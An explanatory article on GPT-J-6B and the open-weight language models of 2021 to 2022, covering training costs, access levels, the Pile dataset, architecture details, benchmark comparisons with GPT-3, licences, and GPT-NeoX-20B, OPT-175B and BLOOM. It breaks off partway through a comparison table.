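# GPT-J and the open-weight language models of 2021 to 2023: what their release meant for research and for misuse

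## Open weights, API access and the cost of training in 2020 and 2021

EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer collective, released the language model GPT-J-6B in June 2021. Anyone could download, run and change it. It was one of several models released between March 2021 and July 2022 that imitated GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI had announced in May 2020 and kept on its own servers. The others were EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta's OPT-175B, and BLOOM, from the research consortium BigScience. Researchers with small budgets used these models for experiments that OpenAI did not allow them to run on GPT-3. Other people adapted GPT-J for online abuse and crime, and one company adapted it for companion chatbots.

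In 2020, hardly anyone could afford to train a model like GPT-3, and OpenAI, which had trained it, would not release the weights. The argument over the later open-weight releases starts from these two facts.

### How a language model is made

A language model of this kind takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, using a very large set of stored numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

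The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text from a huge collection, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained only to predict the next token in 40 GB of internet text. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, because varied web pages contain many examples of people doing those things.

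Fine-tuning changes what a pretrained model does by training it further on a much smaller dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, put the usual size at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The paper focused mainly on adapting the model without fine-tuning. If a user put 10 to 100 examples of a task in the prompt, GPT-3 could often complete the next one with no change to its weights. This made GPT-3 easy to offer as a service, since customers could adapt it to a task just by sending text.

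### What GPT-3 cost to train

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, but Brown and colleagues estimated that this was typically less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the formula the common approximation.

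GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion before rounding), and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The 2020 dollar figure comes from a company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train such models. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li assumed that a chip of the type OpenAI had used could do 28 trillion operations a second, and calculated that training GPT-3 on one such chip would take 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, that comes to $4.6 million. The estimate is rough. Chips seldom sustain their theoretical speed, which would raise the cost, but Li also left out special circuits on the chip that speed up this sort of arithmetic, which would lower it.

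Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later reached a similar estimate by another method in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and counted experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. This gave about $4 million for GPT-3's hardware, with the researchers' pay on top. "A few million dollars" is therefore probably right, but it understates the difficulty for outsiders because it assumes that somebody already owns a suitable cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the machines outright costs ten to a hundred times as much as the share of their value that one training run uses up.

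In practice, only large technology companies and the start-ups they backed could afford to train a model like GPT-3. OpenAI used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Even so, when Brown and colleagues discovered after training that a bug in their filtering had left some benchmark questions in the training text, they decided that they could not afford to train the model again. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) estimated that training a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, cost $80,000 to $1.6 million. A university group with a good grant might have afforded the low end of that range.

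Running a trained model is far cheaper than training one. Brown and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could write 100 pages for a few cents' worth of electricity. The obstacle was memory. Li calculated that GPT-3's weights fill 700 GB at four bytes per parameter, while a large GPU of the time held 48 GB. A person with one such GPU could have done little with GPT-3 even with a copy of the weights, but a model thirty times smaller would have fit.

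### Levels of access

What a researcher can find out about a model depends on how much of it the owner hands over.

The most limited access an owner can offer is text through an API. A customer's program sends text to the owner's computers and receives text back. This is enough to study what the model tends to write. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 complete prompts about six religious groups, including atheists, 800 times each, and counted the words in the results. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with the other religions. Anyone with enough API access could repeat the test. Researchers without access have only the samples the developer chose to publish.

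Some owners also return token probabilities, which let a researcher measure how likely a model is to produce a phrase, even one it would seldom generate. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability of a male word coming next with that of a female one. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations, and the imbalance grew when they put "competent" before the occupation. A researcher with only the generated text could estimate these probabilities by running the same prompt many times, but rare words would require an impractical number of runs.

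In fine-tuning through an API, the customer uploads examples and the owner trains the model on them without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) mentioned this option when it launched its API. Researchers can use it to study how further training changes a model's behaviour, which prompting cannot show because it does not change the weights. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, training it on Amazon reviews until it would write a review for a given star rating and product category. The owner still decides which data and training methods to accept.

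A researcher who has a model's weights can use the model without asking permission. They can also record the numbers that pass through each layer while the model processes a sentence, or alter a few weights and see which answers change. Any study of where a model stores a fact needs this kind of access. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas OpenAI promised its API customers constant upgrades, which make it harder to repeat an experiment from the year before.

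OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, counted academic research on the internals of models among the benefits of open weights. It also warned that people who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards, and that the developer cannot cut off their access. It gave the example of a group of state-backed hackers it had detected, with Microsoft's help, using its later models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the hackers had been running their own copies, OpenAI could not have disrupted them.

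Weights together with the training data let a researcher ask whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for passages that overlapped with benchmark questions. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, 29% of the questions overlapped. GPT-3 got 89.9% of those right and 79.3% of the rest. The gap may come from memorisation, or the overlapping questions may simply have been easier. Outsiders could not look into it, because OpenAI had not published the text. (A developer can give away still more. EleutherAI later released a set of models called Pythia with copies saved during training and the order in which each model had seen its data, so that others could study when a model learns something as well as what it learns.)

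Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, change and pass on the source code from which the program is built. People often call any downloadable model "open source" too, as OpenAI did in 2020, but a model's weights are more like the finished program, and its training code and data are more like the source code. An open-weight model may come with neither, or with a licence that forbids some uses. For example, OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2's weights but only a subset of the web pages used to train it, so others could run and modify the model but could not rebuild it exactly or search all of its training text. EleutherAI published GPT-J's training text as well as its weights.

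### From GPT-2's staged release to GPT-3's API

OpenAI began restricting access to its models with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version's weights, the training code and the dataset, saying it worried that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released only a small version, whose parameter count it first gave as 117 million and later as 124 million. Versions with 345 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Selected partners received the larger versions early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this as an example of staged release, in which the developer publishes a model in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse and study possible harms.

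In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Eric Zelikman argued for withholding GPT-2 because it could be used for astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Paying people to write fake comments is slow and expensive, and comments generated from a template are easy to spot, as had happened with a flood of comments on US internet regulation. GPT-2 would be able to write any number of short, varied, plausible comments on any subject at almost no cost. Zelikman expected someone to reproduce the model within a few months even if OpenAI withheld it, and wanted lawmakers to use that time.

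In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) set out the case against withholding GPT-2. Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, guessed that copying the model would cost about $100,000, allowing for trial and error. A government planning to disrupt a foreign election could easily find that sum, but the small organisations that might study machine-generated text and learn to detect it could not. Withholding the model would therefore shut out many of the defenders and do little to hinder the most dangerous attackers. Howard still valued the few months' warning, and ended with "Frankly, I don't know."

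Both thought that a copy of the model would appear within months and that rich and powerful actors could make their own. They disagreed about who needed the model in the meantime.

Events after GPT-2's release also did not settle whether fears of misuse were exaggerated. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Brown and colleagues, who had been monitoring forums where people discuss malware and fraud, found a burst of discussion about GPT-2 in the spring of 2019 and no successful use of it afterwards. These findings are equally consistent with exaggerated fears and with a model too unreliable to be useful to criminals. In the second case, they are poor evidence about better models.

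OpenAI abandoned staged release with GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an API to a limited group of testers and gave three reasons for not releasing the model: selling access would pay for research, few others could run models that large, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing API access, which it could not do with downloaded weights. Only the last reason is about safety, but it is the one that critics of open release have relied on since. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, and OpenAI (2020) assured everyone else that their API access would continue.

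Academics could apply to a separate access programme. By September, tens of thousands had applied and OpenAI had admitted what it called a very limited number, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. A researcher who wanted to study GPT-3's internal workings had little chance of admission, and even with API access would not have had the weights.

In July 2020, a month after the API opened, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open so that independent researchers could study such models. They would need enough computing power for 3.1 × 10^23 floating-point operations to match OpenAI's training run.

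## GPT-J-6B: how it was built and how it compared with GPT-3

The founders had some computing power from the start because Leahy, who had earlier tried to copy GPT-2, still had access to many of Google's TPUs, processors designed for neural networks. In a light-hearted history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the founders had low hopes for the project but little else to do during the pandemic.

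Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the Discord server, read almost all the discussion and offer to help. The work was unpaid, and Phang and colleagues admit that volunteers sometimes lost interest or delivered their part late. To imitate GPT-3, the group needed a very large collection of text and a program that could train one model on many chips at once.

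### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training text only in outline, so the volunteers put together their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 825 GiB from 22 sources. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up only 18% of the training mix. Biomedical articles make up 14%, a collection of books called Books3 12%, web pages recommended by Reddit users 10%, scientific preprints 9% and computer code from GitHub almost 8%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the company Enron. About 97% of the text is in English. The better sources are repeated during training, with Wikipedia used three times for each pass through the Common Crawl pages.

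Gao and colleagues thought that a varied collection would teach a model more than web pages alone. They trained three models of the same design, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 GB of text from the Pile, a filtered version of Common Crawl and raw Common Crawl respectively. They then measured the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of unseen text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. On computer code, the Pile model needed 0.56 bits, the filtered-web model 1.65 and the raw-web model 0.93. This comparison favours the Pile model because only it had trained on text from the same sources as the test. On LAMBADA, a test from outside the Pile, it barely beat the filtered-web model, with 50.1% against 49.7%.

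"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" also tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and found that it did relatively badly on research papers, code and mathematics. The paper therefore predicted that a model of GPT-3's size would do much better on such text if it were trained on the Pile, but training one to check was too expensive.

Some of the text in the Pile came from people who had never agreed to its use. Books3 was a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the owners of the books had not authorised the site to post them. They also wrote that five of the sources had been collected in breach of a website's terms of service and without giving the writers a chance to consent. They argued that non-commercial use of this kind was fair use under US copyright law, and that the texts were already circulating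 widely. In dealing with offensive content, they excluded a few datasets but generally preferred to document what was in the Pile and let later users decide what to remove. An automatic check flagged a smaller share of words as profane in the Pile as a whole than in its Common Crawl portion.

### From GPT-Neo to GPT-J

The first models trained on the Pile were called GPT-Neo. The volunteers trained models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using a program they wrote with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library that they came to hate. They thought of these models as practice for a much larger one and left them on their hard drives for months. They published the weights on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by the amount of interest.

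By then EleutherAI was working on a replacement. In January, the cloud company CoreWeave had agreed to lend the group enough GPUs to train a model the size of GPT-3, free of charge, if it thanked CoreWeave publicly, made a smaller version that would be easier to run, and published the weights. A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the hardware, and in the meantime the group used its spare TPUs to train GPT-J. The CoreWeave project eventually produced GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022.

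Aran Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang did most of the work on GPT-J. According to Komatsuzaki's release post, *GPT-J-6B* (2021), Komatsuzaki proposed the project, chose the overall plan and the model's settings, and advised Wang, who wrote the code and ran the experiments. Leo Gao tested other models for comparison. Komatsuzaki wrote that the project had taken far fewer hours of work than other large models, and attributed much of the saving to JAX, a newer Google library on which Wang had based the training program.

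Google donated the computing power through its TPU Research Cloud. VentureBeat reported at the time that the programme supports projects on the understanding that researchers will share their code and models. EleutherAI acknowledged that it could not have trained GPT-J without this help. In the newsletter *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) found it "quite mysterious" that Google did not acknowledge its own part.

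### Inside the model

Komatsuzaki and Wang took most of the design from the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of eight that Brown and colleagues had trained. The figures below come from EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model card that accompanies the weights.

GPT-J can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time, from the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. It uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length, 4,096, is the model's width. The vectors pass through 28 layers in turn, each of which adjusts them. The model then converts the vector for the latest token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

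Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For example, in "The dog chased the cat until it", the vector for "it" can pick up information from the vectors for "dog" and "cat". The block has 16 heads, which work independently and can pick up different kinds of information. Each head uses vectors of 256 numbers, so together the 16 heads account for the full width of 4,096. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 16,384 numbers, sets many of them close to zero, and compresses the result back to 4,096.

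These dimensions determine the size of the model. In each layer, attention has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 67 million weights. The feed-forward block has two of 4,096 × 16,384, or 134 million, about two thirds of the layer's weights. The 28 layers together contain 5.64 billion weights. The tables that convert tokens into vectors and back add 0.41 billion, which brings the total to the 6.05 billion listed on the model card.

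GPT-J's attention heads are twice as wide as those in the comparable GPT-3 model, which made training faster with very little loss of quality. Its architecture also differs from GPT-3's in two other ways.

**Rotary position embeddings.** To calculate how much one token should draw on an earlier one, an attention head computes a query vector for the later token and a key vector for the earlier one, multiplies their matching numbers and adds the products. The result doesn't depend on where the two tokens are, so attention alone doesn't account for word order. OpenAI's GPT models address this by learning a separate vector for each position and adding it to the token's own vector.

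Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys instead. Take two numbers from a query and treat them as an arrow on a sheet of paper. If the token is at position m, turn the arrow by m times a fixed angle θ. Do the same with the matching two numbers in the key of the token at position n, turning that arrow by nθ. If the arrows originally pointed in directions a and b, their contribution to the sum is now

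(length of query arrow) × (length of key arrow) × cos(a − b + (m − n)θ)

The attention score depends on the tokens' positions only through m − n, the distance between them, so position affects two tokens three places apart in the same way at the start of a text as at the end. Different pairs of numbers rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. The fast pairs distinguish nearby positions, and the slow ones distinguish distant positions. GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each head and leaves the rest unchanged.

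Jianlin Su had developed rotary position embedding in a series of blog posts and a preprint earlier in 2021. Chinese researchers were already taking an interest in it when EleutherAI published an explanation in English, reporting that the method matched or beat the alternatives in EleutherAI's tests. For GPT-J, Komatsuzaki claimed only "slightly better performance". The method has since become standard. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) call it a core component of modern models for language, images and 3D data in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*.

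**Parallel blocks.** In the usual design, the feed-forward block has to wait for the attention block. If x is the vector that enters a layer and y the one that leaves it, then, leaving out some rescaling:

usual design: h = x + attention(x), then y = h + feedforward(h)

GPT-J: y = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x)

The change saves time because the chips exchange results once per layer instead of twice. Training GPT-J took more memory than one chip had, so Wang's program divided the weights of each layer among several. Each chip could then compute only part of a block's output, and the chips had to send one another their parts and add them up. The usual design needs two exchanges because the feed-forward block cannot start until the attention block's output is complete. In GPT-J, each chip adds together its own parts of both outputs before the exchange. The same saving applies when the program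 works backwards through the layers to adjust the weights.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* reports that running the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel let Wang's program process 15% more tokens per second. The drawback is that a feed-forward block can no longer use the output of the attention block in the same layer. The paper reports little difference in how well the parallel and sequential designs learned, but it mentions only the early part of training.

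### The training run

Wang trained the model on 402 billion tokens in 383,500 steps. At each step the program made predictions for about 1.05 million tokens, equivalent to 512 passages of the maximum length, and then adjusted the weights once. The run took about five weeks on a TPU v3-256 pod, a cluster with 256 processor cores.

EleutherAI gives the training compute as 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule from the previous section gives the same answer:

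6 × (6.05 × 10^9) × (4.02 × 10^11) ≈ 1.46 × 10^22 FLOP

Komatsuzaki reported that GPT-J trained at 151,000 tokens per second. At that rate, training on 402 billion tokens would take 31 days without interruptions. GPT-Neo had trained at 148,000 tokens per second on the same hardware with fewer than half as many parameters, so the new program did more than twice as much useful computation per second.

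At the chip speed and rental price that Li assumed for GPT-3, GPT-J's final run would have cost about $220,000, not counting the earlier experiments. That is a small fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but a lot for a group of volunteers. Without Google's donation, they would probably have had to stop at a model like GPT-Neo.

The 402 billion tokens are roughly one pass through the Pile. Gao and colleagues counted about 0.29 tokens per byte, and the Pile is 1,254 GiB when repeated sources are counted each time they appear. Multiplying the two gives 395 billion tokens.

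### Scores against GPT-3

EleutherAI compared the models on four tests of language and common sense. In each case the model received the question without any worked examples.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. It includes only passages in which people could guess the word after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so a model has to use the earlier sentences. In Winogrande, the model must identify which of two things an ambiguous word refers to, as in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big". HellaSwag gives the beginning of an everyday activity, and the model must pick the only one of four continuations that makes sense. In PIQA, the model must pick which of two methods would work for a practical task, such as getting a stain out of a shirt.

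A model that only predicts text can answer multiple-choice questions because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. The testing program computes the probability of each option and counts the most likely one as the model's answer.

| | Guessing | GPT-J | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | about 0% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
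| HellaSwag | 25% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| PIQA | 50% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

(The card puts guessing on PIQA at 25%, which must be a slip, since each question has two options.)

GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size, scoring slightly higher on Winogrande and 0.6 to 1.5 points lower on the other three tests. It had 10% fewer parameters but used about 25% more training compute, because Wang trained it on more text. EleutherAI's earlier models had not come as close to GPT-3. GPT-Neo 2.7B scored five to seven points below the GPT-3 model of the same size on three of the four tests.

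The full GPT-3 was clearly better. It had 29 times as many parameters as GPT-J and about 21 times the training compute. GPT-J made 60% more mistakes on HellaSwag and about a quarter more on LAMBADA and PIQA. The table probably makes GPT-J look closer to GPT-3 than it was, because it leaves out tests with worked examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues had presented learning from such examples as GPT-3's main strength and had found that larger models were better at it.

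EleutherAI warns on the card that the scores might not be directly comparable. The GPT-3 figures in the table come from OpenAI's paper, while the GPT-J figures come from EleutherAI's testing program, and small differences in how a tester words a question can change the score. EleutherAI also ran its program on the models in OpenAI's API. OpenAI had not said how large these were, but the best of them, Davinci, was widely taken to be the full GPT-3. Davinci scored 75%, 72%, 78% and 80% on the four tests, within two points of OpenAI's figures for the 175-billion-parameter model. If they are the same model, differences of a point or two, like those between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, may come from the testing alone, but the gap of almost 13 points between GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag is too large to be explained that way.

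EleutherAI could also use its program to compare GPT-J with Curie, the second-best model in the API, under the same conditions. Curie scored 69.3%, 65.6%, 68.5% and 77.9%, again close to GPT-J. EleutherAI believed that Curie was the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, largely because its scores matched. But it also suspected that OpenAI kept fine-tuning the API models, so this comparison is imperfect too.

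The card also warns of contamination, because EleutherAI had not removed the test questions from the Pile before training GPT-J on it. GPT-3's training text contained some of them too, so readers cannot tell from the table which model gained more from the overlap. For GPT-J, at least, outsiders could search the training text for the questions.

When GPT-J was released, a larger English model of the same type, Megatron-11B, was already available to download, but several people who tried its weights could not reproduce its reported quality. Leahy told VentureBeat that GPT-J was the best open model of its kind "by a pretty wide margin". The scores support this claim. GPT-J beat GPT-Neo 2.7B by 3.5 to 10 points on every test, and GPT-2 by more than that on two of them.

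### Code and other samples

The prediction about the Pile and computer code held up well. A month after GPT-J's release, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write programs. To test it, the researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model has to write the rest. The testers then run the function on several inputs and count it as correct only if every output is right.

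GPT-J solved 11.4% of the problems on the first attempt according to the paper's summary, or 11.6% according to its detailed results, while GPT-3 solved none. The summary does not include the size of the GPT-3 model, and the largest plain GPT model in the paper's charts has 12 billion parameters, so OpenAI may not have tested the full version. Still, that 12-billion-parameter model was twice the size of GPT-J and solved none of the problems.

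Chen and colleagues pointed to the training text as the difference between the two families. About 8% of the Pile was code from GitHub, while OpenAI had not deliberately collected any code for GPT-3. The choice of text mattered more for this task than the number of parameters. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, and a version with 300 million parameters, one twentieth of GPT-J's size, solved 13.2%.

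GPT-J's score has held up in later testing. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that it scored 12.2% on the original problems and 10.4% when the average number of checks per problem was raised from fewer than ten to about 775. GPT-4 scored 88.4% and 76.2%. Programmers in 2021 could not have relied on GPT-J for much, but researchers could examine its internals to study how a language model writes code.

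Komatsuzaki's post included samples of GPT-J's output. Given a single multiplication question, the model answered correctly, then wrote several more arithmetic questions and got those right. The Pile, on which it was trained, contains a large set of such questions. Asked to prove a simple algebra theorem, that any cyclic group is abelian, it produced something that looked like a proof but assumed the conclusion halfway through. Komatsuzaki presented this as evidence of "a huge gap with human-level accuracy", although VentureBeat reported that GPT-J could prove the theorem. A list of facts about geese began sensibly but later included the claim that they can fly at 1,000 miles per hour.

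### Licence and limits on use

EleutherAI published the weights under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work, as long as they pass on the licence and the copyright notices. Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax*, a catalogue page that reproduces Wang's documentation, lists the available downloads: a small file for running the model, a 61 GB file with everything needed to continue training it, and copies that Wang had saved partway through the run. Anyone could also try the model on a web page without downloading it.

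EleutherAI is much more cautious in the model card than in the licence. It states that GPT-J is not a product, that nobody should deploy it without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and that it is unsuitable as it stands for direct interaction with people. It warns that the Pile contains profanity and other abrasive language and that the model may produce offensive text unexpectedly, and it recommends that a person check or filter the output before publication. It also says that users should never rely on the model for facts, since the most likely next token is often not the accurate one. The model is also unsuitable for translation or for languages other than English.

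A later addition to the model card explains that GPT-J will not answer like ChatGPT, because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Given a question, it might answer, or it might continue with a list of further questions, as a web page might. Users could change this by fine-tuning the model themselves. The licence did not require them to follow the card's advice, and EleutherAI could not tell whether they did.

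## GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM: open models approach GPT-3's size

In February 2022 EleutherAI, working with CoreWeave, released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. Meta announced OPT-175B in May, and BigScience released BLOOM in July. In about six months, the size of the largest model that outsiders could obtain rose from 13 billion parameters to 176 billion, slightly more than GPT-3 has. The three developers disagreed about who should get the weights.

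### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI trained the model on 96 Nvidia A100s, the leading GPU of the time. Black and colleagues, the volunteers who built it, report that training took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, and covered about 473 billion tokens, a little more than one pass through the Pile. The usual rule gives the compute:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4.73 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Training GPT-NeoX-20B took almost four times as much computation as GPT-J and less than a fifth as much as GPT-3. Its design is nearly the same as GPT-J's. Testing different training settings on a model this large would have taken too much computation, so EleutherAI's volunteers chose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, between those OpenAI had published for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They also built a new vocabulary from the Pile, with single tokens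 for runs of up to 24 spaces, so that indented code takes up fewer tokens.

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper reports a programming mistake. Each layer of the model rescales its input before passing it to the attention and feed-forward blocks. EleutherAI meant to use one rescaling step for both blocks, as in GPT-J, but its code gave each block its own. EleutherAI noticed too late to restart training, though small experiments afterwards suggested that the mistake made no difference.

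GPT-NeoX-20B scored between GPT-J and Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API, on most tests. Without worked examples, it answered 25.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 17.0% for GPT-J and 40.9% for Davinci. It did unusually well at arithmetic, getting 68% of two-digit subtractions right, while Davinci got 58% and GPT-J 22%. Black and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that it understands arithmetic better. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in the Pile, and the same is probably true of GPT-NeoX-20B.

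Anyone could download the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B under a permissive licence. EleutherAI also published the training code and copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps, and the training data, the Pile, was already public. GPT-NeoX-20B was the smallest of the three models released in 2022 and the one that outsiders could examine most fully.

### OPT-175B and Meta's logbook

Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters that largely copies the design in OpenAI's paper. Meta trained the largest on 992 A100 GPUs. The training text came from books, news, parts of the Pile and a large archive of Reddit conversations. After removing duplicates, which were common in the Pile, the researchers had about 180 billion tokens. They therefore used much of the text more than once to reach the 300 billion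 tokens used to train GPT-3.

Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tests and did worse on three. With them, it fell somewhat further behind on average. It was more likely than Davinci to produce toxic text, but it was also better at recognising racist and sexist statements. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training data explained both results, although Davinci may also have had safety controls that GPT-3 originally lacked.

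Meta released the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave out the weights of OPT-175B only on request. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure its faults first. Unlike EleutherAI, Meta could turn applicants away, but it had no more control than EleutherAI over what an approved researcher did with the files.

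Meta also published its engineers' training logbook, which records the kinds of problems that papers usually leave out. At the best speed Meta reported, the calculations for OPT-175B would have taken roughly four weeks, but the engineers spent about two months dealing with hardware failures. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and removed more than 100 machines from service, and the software restarted the run an estimated 70 or more times.

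Several times, the model's prediction error also began to rise instead of fall. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate. They logged failed remedies too, such as switching to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, which soon stopped making progress. A team planning a similar run could use the log to judge how many spare machines and how much staff time to allow for, and which warning signs to watch for. The log also makes estimates of cost and emissions more realistic. Meta put the training run's emissions at 75 tons of carbon dioxide, and the total at about twice that once it included preliminary experiments and lost time.

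### BLOOM's open process

BigScience began when the French state awarded it computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models, organised the project with French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final training run used 384 A100s for three and a half months and covered 366 billion tokens.

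Participants chose much of the text themselves. Any three people fluent in a language could add it if they agreed to select the sources and oversee how the project processed them. The collection, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English makes up about 30%, compared with about 97% of the Pile. Some languages have little text. ROOTS contains only about 90 megabytes of Yoruba, and the model translated between Yoruba and Swahili very badly.

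BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text, and it respected limits on redistribution. It could therefore publish only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, and researchers who needed the rest had to apply. EleutherAI had released the whole Pile, including books whose owners had not given permission. BigScience's approach was fairer to owners, but it made it harder for outsiders to check what BLOOM was trained on.

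Anyone could download BLOOM's weights, under a new licence that forbids 13 kinds of use. The restrictions also cover models made by fine-tuning BLOOM or by training on its output. The licence gave BigScience legal grounds to object to misuse it heard of, but no technical means to prevent it.

BigScience published its preparatory work as well as the finished model. Its researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters to compare ways of representing word order, and found that ALiBi did better than the rotary embeddings used in GPT-J. ALiBi weakens the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Other teams could also reuse BigScience's programs for cleaning text and writing test prompts, and read its public account of the training run.

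Meta and BigScience both released detailed training records, so outsiders could compare two runs of nearly the same size. BLOOM's prediction error jumped only once, and its run needed far less intervention than OPT-175B's. Le Scao and colleagues attribute much of this stability to the number format. Both teams stored weights in 16 bits, but Meta used float16, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BigScience had seen training break down with float16 in a trial run of a 104-billion-parameter model, so it switched to bfloat16, which has a much wider range but less precision. BLOOM also had an extra rescaling step that made training steadier but reduced quality somewhat, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

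### Open and closed models by date

The table compares the largest open model of GPT-3's type at each date with the largest closed model that its developer had publicly disclosed. It leaves out Chinese and Korean models, models that use only some of their weights for each token, and the faulty Megatron-11B. It also leaves out Google's open models T5 (11 billion parameters) and its multilingual version (13 billion) because, unlike GPT-3, they have a separate component for reading the input. Most of the compute figures come from the usual rule.

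| Date | Largest open model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Largest known closed model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.8 × 10^21 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
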